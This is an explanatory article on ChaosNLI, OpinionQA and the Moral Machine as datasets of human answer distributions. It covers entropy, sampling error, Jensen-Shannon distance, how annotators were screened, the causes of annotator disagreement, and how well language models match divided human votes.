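# ChaosNLI, OpinionQA and the Moral Machine as benchmarks of human responses: what they measure and how they differ

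## What it means to test a model against the spread of human answers

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Researchers compare such models on benchmarks, which are usually fixed sets of questions with an answer key. ChaosNLI, OpinionQA and the Moral Machine instead record how many people gave each answer to a question. Researchers use these counts to test whether a model's answers divide the way people's do.

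*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, which contains 100 human judgments on each of 4,645 short questions about what a text implies or which of two events better explains a story. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, which uses Pew Research polls to show how the US public and 60 demographic groups answered 1,498 multiple-choice questions. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million choices, recorded on the Moral Machine website, about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash.

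### One correct answer or a hundred answers

In an invented example, one hundred people read the sentence "Anna left the office carrying an umbrella" and judge whether it follows that Anna expected rain. They can answer "it follows", "it contradicts the text" or "neither". Sixty pick "neither", since Anna may carry an umbrella every day. Thirty-five pick "it follows", and five pick "it contradicts the text".

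The maker of an ordinary benchmark would enter "neither" in the answer key and discard the other 40 votes. Suppose one model puts 98% of its probability on "neither" and 1% on each of the other answers, while a second puts 50% on "it follows", 45% on "neither" and 5% on contradiction. By the answer key, the first model is right and the second is wrong. Compared with the hundred people's answers, however, the second model does better, because it has only 15 percentage points of its probability in the wrong place, while the first has 38.

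This second kind of test uses the human response distribution, the share of respondents who chose each answer, as its target. Researchers compare it with the model response distribution, the share or probability that the model gives to each answer to the same question.

Nie and colleagues argue for testing models against the spread of human answers, though it is a harder target, because people read everyday language differently depending on context and background knowledge. They think a single correct label suits an exam, where the examiner tests a settled norm. The case is simpler for opinions, because a question about gun laws has no correct answer. Awad and colleagues likewise asked visitors to the Moral Machine which outcome they preferred rather than which one was right.

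However, the five people who saw a contradiction in the umbrella question may have had an unusual reading in mind, or they may have clicked the wrong button. The vote count is the same either way, so a model that reproduces the five votes can get credit for predicting carelessness. ChaosNLI therefore screened its annotators with questions on which nearly everyone agrees.

The distribution can also give some people's answers more weight than others. If a survey sample does not match the population, the survey organisation can assign each respondent a weight, and Santurkar and colleagues add up these weights instead of counting each respondent once. Suppose ten of the hundred people are over 65, but this age group makes up 20% of the population. Each older respondent then counts double, and each younger one counts for slightly less than one. If nine of the ten older people and 51 of the 90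 younger ones chose "neither", the share for "neither" rises from 60% to about 63%.

### Entropy

Some questions divide people far more than others, and entropy expresses the degree of division as one number. For a question with k possible answers, chosen by shares p₁ to pₖ of the respondents, the formula is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ)

An answer that nobody chose adds nothing. When everyone agrees the sum is zero, and it reaches its maximum when all answers are equally common. For two answers that split 95 to 5:

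H = 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.070 + 0.216 ≈ 0.29

For a 50/50 split:

H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1

A model that always gives the majority answer misses the human distribution by 5 points in the first case and by 50 in the second, so an answer key loses the most information about human answers on high-entropy questions.

Comparing entropy figures requires knowing the base of the logarithm and the number of possible answers. *Chaos NLI*, the page that accompanies the data of Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), uses base 2 and lists an entropy of 0.436 for a 91/9 split and 0.951 for a 76/20/4 split. A 50/50 split has an entropy of 1 in base 2 but 0.69 with natural logarithms. The umbrella question, at 60/35/5, has a base-2 entropy of 1.19, which is higher than that of a coin toss, but the maximum for three answers is 1.58. Dividing by the maximum gives 0.75, and figures normalized this way always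 lie between 0 and 1.

Entropy also ignores which answers people chose and how those answers are ordered. A 95/5 split has the same entropy as a 5/95 split, so a model can match the human entropy exactly while favouring the less popular answer. A public split evenly between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" has the same entropy as one split evenly between "strongly agree" and "somewhat agree". Researchers therefore have to measure the distance between the model's distribution and the human one, and the three datasets need different measures.

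### Sampling error

The 60% in the umbrella example is an estimate. Another hundred people from the same population might well produce 56% or 65%, and this variation between samples is called sampling error. Its typical size for a share p among n respondents is √(p(1−p)/n), which here gives √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points. Roughly 95 samples in 100 fall within twice that distance of the true share. If the true share is 60%, a sample of 100 people will therefore usually produce a figure between 50% and 70%, and a sample of 1,000 will usually produce one between about 57% and 63%.

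Nie and colleagues measured how much the distribution of answers changes with a new group of people. They randomly chose 200 questions from each of the three parts of ChaosNLI and collected another 100 judgments on each question from people who had not taken part before. The average distance between the old and new distributions was between 0.04 and 0.07, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Even a model that predicted the true shares exactly would not score zero, because the recorded shares differ slightly from them.

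A model's distance from the human distribution therefore has to be compared with a floor, the distance that sampling variation in the human answers would produce on its own. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a test built on economic games and personality questionnaires, estimated this floor by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples at random from the existing human answers. On average, the best model's distance on each task was still 4.6 times the floor, so most of the gap comes from the models. When the human sample is small, sampling variation accounts for more of the distance. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, used a sample of 263 people. Respondents held out from that sample scored only about 0.83 against the others, where a perfect match would be 1.

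The problem grows when researchers divide a sample into groups. For the ten people over 65 in the invented survey, the range around a true share of 60% is about 30 points in either direction, which makes the figure nearly useless as a target. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that covers all three datasets, therefore tests demographic groups only on five large surveys. It also leaves out combinations such as women aged 30 to 49. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) tests models on about 100 respondents per question but always estimates the human distribution from the full survey as a precaution.

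Any distribution estimated by counting sampled answers has sampling error, including a model's. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) drew 30 answers at random from known human distributions. On average, the resulting counts put 11.5% of the probability on the wrong answers, even though the samples came from the correct distribution.

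Adding respondents reduces sampling error, but it doesn't make the sample more representative. The Moral Machine has so many answers that its sampling error is negligible, though Awad and colleagues acknowledge that its sample is self-selected. Its answers therefore give a precise estimate only of what visitors to the site prefer. Survey weights can correct for known imbalances, such as in age, but they work much less well for whatever led some people to answer and others not to.

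### Three ways to obtain a model's distribution

When a hundred people each answer a question once, their answers form a distribution. A model is a single system, so researchers have to decide what counts as its spread of answers. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compares eight procedures, which are variations on three basic ideas.

**Probabilities of the answer letters.** The researcher labels the options A, B and C and asks the model for a letter. Before the model writes anything, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. The researcher takes the probabilities of the three letters and rescales them to add up to 1. If A has 0.54, B 0.30 and C 0.06, the distribution is 60%, 33% and 7%. One query is enough, but the model's provider has to disclose these probabilities, and some disclose only the highest few.

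In **repeated sampling**, the researcher asks the model the same question many times, gets one answer each time, and counts the answers. This requires some randomness in the model's output, which a setting called temperature controls. The method works with any model and lets the model write out some reasoning before it answers. However, *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), which studies choices of travel destination, reports that a single distribution takes thousands of queries to capture rare answers reliably. Meister and colleagues reduce the number of queries by asking for a sequence of 30 answers in one reply. In another variant, each query describes a different person, so the counts resemble the results of a small survey.

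To get a **verbalized distribution**, the researcher asks the model to write down the share of responses each answer would get. In an example from *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), the question is how much people trust vaccines, and the model returns 0.7 for "a lot", 0.2 for "somewhat" and 0.05 for each of the two remaining answers. If the figures don't add up to 1, the researcher rescales them.

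These three methods measure different quantities. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) calls the letter probabilities a model's behavior and the verbalized percentages its knowledge. A model may write that 60% of people would choose "neither" and 35% "it follows", yet choose "neither" every time it answers the question itself. How close to people the model appears can therefore depend on whether a study reports its estimates or its own answers.

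### Resemblance and simulation

Researchers can use the same human answers to study two different questions, depending on the prompt, the text they give the model.

In the first kind of test, the prompt contains only the question, and the researcher looks for the people whose answers the model's answers resemble. This was the main purpose of OpinionQA, and Santurkar and colleagues call the result representativeness. In the second kind, called simulation, the prompt also describes a group, and the model predicts how that group answered. If the prompt places the hundred respondents in a desert town where people carry umbrellas against the sun, the model should move its prediction for the umbrella question towards "neither". OpinionQA also supports this use, under the name steerability, for example with an instruction to answer as a Democrat would.

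In simulation, a closer match is a better prediction, but it is much less clear what a good result would be when the test is how closely a model's own answers resemble people's. Without a description of a group, a model gives a single distribution of answers, which can't match groups that disagree. If 80% of one party and 20% of another support a measure, any single figure misses the two by at least 30 points on average. One possible aim is to match the US public as a whole, but Santurkar and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable. They present OpinionQA as a way to find out whose views a model reflects, not as a score to maximize.

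A model's answers can also resemble a population's for reasons that have little to do with shared views. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their World Values Survey answers matched the percentages that one model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, wrote out when the prompt named no country. Mongolia came second, about level with the United States, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text in training. Mongolian respondents spread their answers almost evenly over the options, so any model that hedges by spreading its percentages will match them closely.

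A simulation test can be about a specific group even when it doesn't seem to be. When Hu and colleagues test a model on everyone who answered a dataset's questions, the prompt still states who those people were, for instance US-based workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. A high score means that the model predicts these workers' answers well, not that it would answer as they did if asked the question without that description.

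## ChaosNLI: 100 judgments on each of 4,645 inference questions

Nie and colleagues built ChaosNLI from questions in three existing datasets, each of which gives one accepted answer per question. They collected a hundred new answers to each question from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

### Two kinds of question

Two-thirds of the questions (3,113) test natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text. The annotator reads a short text (the premise) and a statement about it (the hypothesis), then labels the statement "entailment" if it is definitely correct given the text, "contradiction" if it is definitely incorrect, and "neutral" if it is neither. In the example from the instructions, the text is "A guitarist is playing in a band", the statement is "Some people are performing", and the answer is entailment.

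The Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI) supplied 1,514 of these questions. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built it for *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) by showing workers a photo's caption without the photo and asking them to write one statement that is definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one that is definitely false. Starting from a concrete scene removes some ambiguity about whether two sentences describe the same event. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if they do, which workers could usually assume with a photo in mind.

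The other 1,599 come from the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI). *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) used much the same method, but with ten kinds of written and spoken American English instead of captions. ChaosNLI draws on MNLI's "matched" development set, which researchers keep out of training and use to check their models. The set covers fiction, government documents, magazine articles, telephone calls and travel guides.

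The remaining 1,532 questions ask which of two explanations is likelier, a task called abductive NLI, or αNLI. In an easy example from the slides of Nie and colleagues, a story begins "It was a very hot summer day" and ends "He felt much better!" The annotator chooses between "He decided to run in the heat" and "He drank a glass of ice cold water". For *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues took the beginnings and endings of five-sentence stories. Some workers wrote what might have happened in between, and others changed up to five words to make a less plausible version. The accepted answer is the explanation written as the plausible one, so it doesn't come from a vote.

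### How the selection affects the entropy

Each question in the SNLI and MNLI development sets has five labels, one intended by its writer and four from other workers. Any label with at least three votes became the accepted answer. All five labels match on about 58% of the questions checked this way in each corpus. Nie and colleagues wanted to study disagreement, so they kept only the questions with exactly three matching labels, about 15% of the SNLI development set and 16% of the MNLI one. This rule also excludes the questions that divided the original annotators most, the roughly 2% on which no label got three votes.

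As expected, the selected questions have high entropy. The average is 0.80 bits for the SNLI part, where the maximum for three labels is 1.58. In a pilot study, Nie and colleagues collected 50 judgments on each of 100 SNLI questions whose five original labels all agreed, and the average entropy was only 0.31 bits. Their published comparison with the uniform baseline implies an average of about 1.07 bits for the MNLI part and 0.41 for αNLI, where the maximum is 1.

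These averages describe only the selected questions, so they don't measure how often people disagree about inferences in general. For this reason, *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026), which reuses the 3,113 NLI questions, limits every conclusion to low-agreement items.

Five votes are also only a rough guide to how a hundred people will label a question. If 90% of people would give a question the same label, exactly three of five people chosen at random will choose that label about 7% of the time. Some questions on which nearly everyone agrees were therefore selected by chance.

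Nie and colleagues relabelled the whole αNLI development set. People either agree strongly on these questions or divide almost evenly, with fewer cases in between. Nie and colleagues expect the full SNLI and MNLI development sets to look similar, because the questions they left out would add a large group with strong agreement. But the αNLI questions aren't a neutral sample of everyday explanations either. Bhagavatula and colleagues had several candidate pairs of explanations for each story and used BERT, a 2018 language model, to select pairs that were hard to tell apart.

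### Recruiting and checking the annotators

Crowdsourcing projects often measure data quality by how much the annotators agree, and they take the majority answer to filter out careless ones. Neither method works when disagreement is the object of study, so Nie and colleagues prepared a separate set of test questions with clear answers. They sampled questions from the training sets of the three source datasets, collected 50 judgments on each, and kept those on which more than 95% of people gave the same answer.

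Each worker first took an onboarding test of five easy questions from this unanimous set and failed if they got any wrong. Those who passed answered 10 to 12 training questions. After each wrong answer they saw the accepted label and a reminder to concentrate, and anyone who scored below 75% could not continue. In the main task, each question had a 10% chance of being a hidden check from the unanimous set. Nie and colleagues blocked workers who scored below 75% on these checks or got four in a row wrong.

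The onboarding test for the SNLI and MNLI questions rejected 39.9% of workers, and later checks blocked another 14.1%. For αNLI, the figures were 7.4% and 1.3%. Guessing is easier with αNLI's two options than with the three in SNLI and MNLI, which may account for part of the difference. Someone who clicks at random passes five two-way questions once in 32 attempts, and five three-way questions once in 243. The paper's text says that onboarding removed more than half of the workers, which doesn't match the 39.9% in its table, though the two SNLI and MNLI figures add up to 54%.

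Between 1,639 and 1,903 workers contributed to each part of the final data, judging 80 to 92 questions each on average. The 100 people who judged one question were therefore mostly different from the 100 who judged the next. Data collection took about a month. Workers earned up to 50 cents on average for a batch of ten questions, and the median time was 10 to 13 seconds per question, so the top rate was roughly $14 to $18 an hour.

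### Screening for agreement in a study of disagreement

This procedure selects annotators who agree with others, which could bias a measure of disagreement. Nie and colleagues reduced the problem by testing workers only on questions where almost everyone gives the same answer. A worker who misses that "The man is sleeping" contradicts a caption about a man inspecting a uniform is probably not reading. On the questions being studied, annotators were free to differ, and were told to choose the best category when they felt uncertain.

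Studies of crowdsourcing support this choice. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three common filters that look for annotators with unusual answers across a whole dataset, using two datasets whose creators had already identified the careless workers. The filters often removed people who sincerely disagreed. Most careless workers were hard to distinguish from everyone else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time rather than random ones. Fleisig and colleagues suggest unambiguous test questions as an additional signal, and such questions do catch a worker who clicks "neutral" every time. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) also recommends test questions with sufficiently certain answers, because controversial ones can't show whether an annotator is making an effort. It adds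 that the test questions should look like the others, so that workers can't make an effort only on the tests.

Still, the screening probably removed some careful people. A strict reader could answer "neutral" because the guitarist's band may be rehearsing, not performing. Someone who reads every text this way would fail the onboarding test, so the final data would contain fewer "neutral" labels. Even workers who stayed in the study and had some practice got only about 92% of the unanimous questions right. At that accuracy, the chance of answering five in a row correctly is 0.92⁵, or 66%. If the onboarding questions were no easier than the rest of the set, about a third of workers as accurate as the final annotators would have failed. Nie and colleagues chose easy ones, so the true share is probably smaller.

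The instructions may also have reduced disagreement. They included a warning that an automatic detector would estimate each worker's accuracy and that a low estimate could lead to disqualification. On a contested question, this gives workers a reason to choose the answer they expect others to give, even if they read the text differently. The published data can't be used to measure the strength of these effects, because they contain no answers from the people who failed.

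The files released by Nie and colleagues also don't show who the annotators were. They list each question's text, its old labels and the new label counts, but no demographic data or annotator identifiers. Researchers therefore can't compare older and younger annotators, reweight the sample to match a population, or check whether the same people repeatedly choose "neutral". Such gaps are common. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025, and found information on annotators' language proficiency for only 24% of them and on training for 18.7%. ChaosNLI's documentation of training is better than most.

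### The parachute and the headphones

The caption of one SNLI question describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the statement is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". Three of the original five labels were entailment and two were neutral, so entailment became the accepted answer. Of the hundred new annotators, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral. The extra judgments confirm that people disagree on this question and give a better estimate of how evenly they divide. Both answers are reasonable, because a person under a parachute is coming down safely, but someone gliding at sunrise may be doing it for fun, with no danger to escape. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) uses 450 of the MNLI questions to classify the causes of such disagreement.

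In another SNLI question, the new judgments changed the majority answer. The caption describes a woman on a bench with headphones on, and the statement is "A woman is listening to music". She might instead be listening to a podcast, or to nothing. The original labels were again three for entailment and two for neutral, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral and 7 chose entailment.

SNLI lists the label from the statement's writer first, and for this question the first label is entailment. If Nie and colleagues kept that order, the other four workers were tied and the writer's label decided the accepted answer. If only 7% of people would choose entailment, at least two of four workers would choose it about 3% of the time. That is unlikely for any single question, but Nie and colleagues chose their 1,514 questions from 10,000 because the original votes were close, which made them more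 likely to include such cases. The original annotators may also have differed from the new ones, since Bowman and colleagues relied mainly on about 30 trusted workers for these labels.

The majority label changed on 24.97% of the SNLI questions and 31.77% of the MNLI questions. Neutral gained the most in SNLI, going from 677 majorities to 813, while entailment gained the most in MNLI, going from 513 to 741. Nie and colleagues have no firm explanation for this difference. Ties can account for very few of the changes, because Choi found only 28 tied majorities among the 3,113 questions.

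The changed labels make up 3.78% of the full SNLI development set and 5.08% of the MNLI one. These are minimum figures, since nobody relabelled the questions on which four or five of the original annotators had agreed. For αNLI the rate is 10.64%, but the old label there records which explanation the question's makers intended to be better, so the rate is the share of questions on which most people preferred the other explanation.

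### The Jensen-Shannon distance

To compare a model with the hundred annotators, Nie and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon distance (JSD). Let p be the human response distribution for a question and q the model's. The calculation starts with their average, m = (p + q)/2, and measures how far each of the two is from it with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For p and k possible answers, this is:

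KL(p‖m) = p₁ ln(p₁/m₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/m₂) + … + pₖ ln(pₖ/mₖ)

The distance is the square root of the mean of the two divergences:

JSD = √(½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m))

It is zero when the distributions are identical, and swapping p and q does not change it. Nie and colleagues give its range as 0 to 1, which is correct for base-2 logarithms. But their published results fit natural logarithms, as in the formula above, which give a maximum of √(ln 2), or about 0.83.

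Suppose a model is certain that the parachute statement is an entailment. The human distribution over entailment, neutral and contradiction is (0.5, 0.5, 0), the model's is (1, 0, 0), and their average is (0.75, 0.25, 0). Then:

KL(p‖m) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.25) ≈ 0.144

KL(q‖m) = 1 × ln(1/0.75) ≈ 0.288

JSD = √(0.072 + 0.144) ≈ 0.46

The same calculation for other predictions gives these distances:

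| Prediction | Parachute (50 entailment, 50 neutral) | Headphones (93 neutral, 7 entailment) |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of entailment | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Certain of neutral | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| One third on each label | 0.36 | 0.49 |

A model that is certain of the majority answer does much better than the uniform baseline on the headphones question. It does worse on the parachute question, even though the uniform baseline puts a third of its probability on contradiction, which nobody chose. The uniform baseline is therefore hard to beat on a collection with many divided questions.

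### Results in 2020

Nie and colleagues tested nine models: base and large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, along with BART, ALBERT and DistilBERT. All are small compared with the models researchers have since tried on the same questions. For the NLI questions, Nie and colleagues trained the models further on more than 900,000 SNLI and MNLI examples with one label each, then used the probabilities the models gave to the three labels. For αNLI, they used about 170,000 training examples.

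The table gives average Jensen-Shannon distances, so lower is better. The human reference is the second panel of a hundred annotators from the previous section. Its distance from the first panel indicates how close a very good prediction could come.

| Part of ChaosNLI | Uniform baseline | Best model | Second human panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| αNLI | 0.321 | 0.213 (RoBERTa-large) | 0.042 |
| SNLI | 0.383 | 0.220 (BART) | 0.061 |
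| MNLI | 0.302 | 0.306 (BERT-base) | 0.070 |

The best models' predictions were three to five times as far from the original annotators' judgments as the second panel's were. On the MNLI questions, all nine models did slightly worse than the uniform baseline. This part has the highest entropy, so equal probabilities are already a fairly good guess, while a model trained on single labels could score much worse by being confident.

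The models could be nearly certain of an answer when people were divided. One αNLI story begins with Ruth playing video games and ends with her winning the game easily. People divided 58 to 42 over whether she had started a new game or challenged a friend to golf, but BERT-large put 99.99% on the new game. Nie and colleagues also report the KL divergence between the human and model distributions, which penalizes this kind of error heavily. BERT-large averaged 3.80 on the αNLI questions, compared with 0.41 for the uniform baseline. But it nearly matched the human distribution on an MNLI question about paying in duty-free shops. People divided 51/3/46 between entailment, neutral and contradiction, and BERT-large gave 50/5/45.

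Models that were better at picking the majority label weren't necessarily closer to the distribution of human labels. On the MNLI questions, the large versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa were more accurate than the base versions, but their predicted distributions were slightly further from the annotators'.

How RoBERTa-large compares with people also depends on which labels count as correct. The model matched MNLI's old accepted labels on 67% of the questions, and the majority of the second panel matched them on 66%. Against the new majority labels, the model scored 64% and the second panel 86%.

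Nie and colleagues sorted the questions by entropy into groups of roughly equal size. Models' accuracy was about 90% in the group where people agreed most and about 50% in the group where they agreed least. In the latter, most models stayed below 60%, and some did no better than chance. Nie and colleagues conclude that models had nearly solved the questions people agree on, and they doubt that it is useful to keep comparing models by their accuracy on the rest. Part of the drop is unavoidable, because a nearly even vote doesn't produce a stable majority. Another hundred people could easily make neutral the majority label for the parachute question, and a model that had answered "entailment" would then be marked wrong.

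## Why annotators disagree in ChaosNLI, and how well language models predict it

The 50/50 vote on the parachute question could come from a hundred people who all thought the statement was about 50% likely to be true and had to pick a label. It could also come from fifty people sure of one reading and fifty sure of another. Some of the votes might also be mistakes.

Researchers emphasize different explanations. Nie and colleagues treat disagreement as an intrinsic property of a population. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which covers inference from text and images, summarizes a now common view that disagreement can be meaningful and may come from ambiguity, plausible differences in interpretation, or the individual annotator. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues accept that people often disagree for good reasons, but argue that real mistakes are hidden among the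 legitimate answers.

### Ten sources of disagreement

In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, the linguists Jiang and de Marneffe looked for possible causes of disagreement in 450 of ChaosNLI's MNLI questions. They identified ten categories, grouped by whether the cause lies in the sentences, the instructions or the annotators.

Five categories concern the meaning of the sentences. A word may be vague, a sentence may imply or presuppose something it doesn't state, an inference may be likely but not certain, or the text may contain typos and fragments. In one example, a speaker says "It's absurd but I can't help it" and Sir James nods. Annotators judged whether it follows that Sir James thinks it's absurd. A nod usually signals agreement, but the text never gives his opinion, and 63 people chose entailment, 35 chose neutral and two chose contradiction.

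Three more categories come from gaps in the instructions, which don't specify whether two sentences refer to the same person or event, what time a statement is about, or how to judge a question. One text mentions a building that Nur Jahan, the wife of Jahangir, built for her father, a Mughal prime minister. The statement says that her husband was prime minister. This is a contradiction if both sentences are about the same term of office, but neutral if the two men could have served at different times. Annotators split 24/45/31 between entailment, neutral and contradiction. The instructions help even less when the statement is a question, because questions are neither true nor false. Given "Where is art?" and "What is the place of virtue?", 59 people chose neutral and 40 chose contradiction.

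The last two categories describe habits of the annotators, who tend to overlook small additions and to choose entailment when two sentences share many words. One text gives the share of a hospital company's beds that are empty. The statement repeats the figure but adds "said the report", and 97 people chose entailment although the text mentions no report. When another statement added that windsurfing equipment was available "all year round", only 7 people overlooked the addition. Jiang and de Marneffe suggest that people more easily overlook additions that are further from the main point of the sentence.

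The most common cause of disagreement was inferences that were likely but uncertain, which affected 165 of the 450 questions, followed by word meaning with 124. A question can have several causes. One of the two linguists classified 400 of the questions alone, so these counts depend heavily on one person's judgment. On 110 questions that both classified, 60 of them from outside ChaosNLI, their agreement was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

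The categories describe possible causes of disagreement, and annotators don't always disagree when one is present. At least 80 of the 100 annotators chose the same label on about 13% of the questions with an uncertain inference and 25% of those with a small addition. The linguists found no cause of disagreement in 11 of the first 400 questions, and on those the most common label received 84 votes on average.

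Jiang and de Marneffe also point out that these percentages can mean different things. In the Sir James example, every annotator may have made the same inference and thought it fairly likely, so 63% could approximate how confident a typical reader is. But in the Nur Jahan example, the 31% who chose contradiction probably read the sentence in a particular way. That figure would then measure how common the reading is rather than how confident any individual is.

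### What annotators write when they explain their labels

In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) asked 48 annotators to explain their answers to 122 MNLI questions, 50 of which are also in ChaosNLI. They collected at least ten responses to each question. Annotators who felt uncertain could choose several labels.

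Annotators chose only one label in 83% of the responses. Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe conclude that much of the variation comes from differences between people rather than from individual uncertainty. But the 83% figure probably overstates how certain people were, because the neutral option read "can be either true or false", so someone who was unsure could choose it alone. Entailment and contradiction made up 53% of all responses.

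The explanations largely confirmed the ten categories but also revealed a new one, which is that people sometimes judge different parts of a statement. One text reports that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos in arguing that only air strikes would be politically acceptable. The statement is that he has a very large following among pundits because of this position. Some annotators judged whether his following was large, and others whether his position on air strikes was the reason for it. This was the only cause identified for 15 of the questions.

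Annotators also sometimes chose the same label for different reasons. In one example, the speaker was sick of winter and the statement was "I'm so sick of summer". One annotator chose contradiction because the text mentions the wrong season. Another chose it because someone who hates dead plants in winter probably loves summer. A model could therefore predict the votes correctly without representing the annotators' reasons.

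Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe had planned to use twelve of the questions to catch careless annotators, because each had received five identical labels in MNLI. The most common label stayed the same on all twelve, but some people gave sensible reasons for other answers. In one question, the text mentions wax models in a museum, and the statement is that thousands of people come to see them. Neutral received 73% of the weight. Entailment received 23%, on the reasoning that museums usually attract many visitors. The wording of the task may have encouraged such answers, because these annotators judged whether a statement was "most likely" true, while ChaosNLI's annotators judged whether it was "definitely correct".

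### Separating mistakes from legitimate variation

Weber-Genzel and colleagues looked for mistakes by having annotators review their own answers. Four people, master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author, labelled 500 MNLI questions from ChaosNLI. They could choose more than one label per question and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label, 1,933 in all. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations for each question, without the writers' names, and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if everyone who chose it for that question later rejected their own explanation.

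The four annotators used 878 labels, counting each label once per question, and 129 of them (14.7%) were errors by this definition. The error rate was 25% for contradiction, 20% for entailment and 6% for neutral. With the errors removed, an average of 1.5 labels per question remained, so mistakes don't explain all of the disagreement. The paper also reports that annotators identified their own errors on 188 questions (37.6%). This must be a different count, since 129 erroneous labels can't be spread over 188 questions. It may include every question on which someone rejected one of their own explanations.

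One question shows how hard it can be to identify a mistake. The text suggests that a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement is that inserts can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, but all four annotators, including that one, later rejected the explanation. Another chose contradiction because the text gives a price in cents, not dollars, and withdrew this answer in the second round, although two of the other three accepted it. If the test is whether at least two colleagues accept a label, rather than whether its own annotator does, the contradiction label counts as valid, but the overall error rate rises to 27%.

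The vote counts in ChaosNLI are a poor guide to these errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 labels by how many of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators chose them. Only 35 of the 100 labels with the fewest votes were errors, so deleting rare answers would remove more valid labels than errors. Many annotators can also misread a text in the same way. One text describes something that sounds convincing when townsfolk say it, and 68 annotators accepted that the townsfolk think it sounds convincing. A second panel would probably make the same mistake, so the stability of ChaosNLI's votes doesn't show that they are free of errors.

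The 14.7% rate doesn't apply to ChaosNLI's own votes. The four annotators spent roughly three minutes per question in the first round (about 26 hours each), while the median for ChaosNLI's MNLI questions was 13 seconds, and faster work probably leads to more mistakes. But ChaosNLI's annotators gave only their best answer, whereas the four could add second choices, which they might easily withdraw later.

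*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses these repeated judgments to separate the difficulty of a question from stable differences between annotators, and *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) uses them to train models to imitate individual annotators' labels and explanations. ChaosNLI can't support either kind of work because it has no annotator identifiers.

### How reasoning affects the predicted distribution

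Many recent language models write out a long series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This helps on questions with one correct answer, but it could hurt when the aim is to reproduce a divided vote. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open reasoning models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, two versions of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b, on all three parts of ChaosNLI. For each question, it recorded the models' scores for the answer letters before and after the reasoning.

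Averaged over the seven models, the results were as follows. A lower divergence means a closer match to the human votes.

| Part of ChaosNLI | Accuracy before reasoning | Accuracy after | Divergence before | Divergence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 64% | 65% | 0.085 | 0.078 |
| SNLI | 66% | 77% | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| αNLI | 82% | 88% | 0.102 | 0.087 |

Reasoning brought nearly every model closer to the human distribution, even where it didn't improve accuracy. On the MNLI questions, five of the seven models were less accurate with reasoning, but only one, Seed-OSS-36B, moved further from the human distribution.

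The paper's text calls its measure the Jensen-Shannon divergence, but the formula in the appendix includes a square root, which would make it the Jensen-Shannon distance. The figures only make sense as divergences, because a distance of 0.078 on MNLI would put these models almost level with the second human panel of Nie and colleagues, at 0.070. If they are divergences, the models did only slightly better than the uniform baseline. Squaring that baseline's average distances from 2020 gives about 0.09 for MNLI, 0.15 for SNLI and 0.10 for αNLI, close to the models' figures before reasoning.

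The way Chen, Hu and colleagues calculate probabilities helps explain this. A model gives each answer letter a raw score. The usual conversion, softmax, turns small differences between scores into large differences in probability. For example, it converts scores of 20, 18 and 16 into 87%, 12% and 2%. To preserve the relative scores, Chen, Hu and colleagues instead divide each score by the total, which gives 37%, 33% and 30%. They report that the scores were typically above 10, so even a clear preference produces a nearly uniform distribution.

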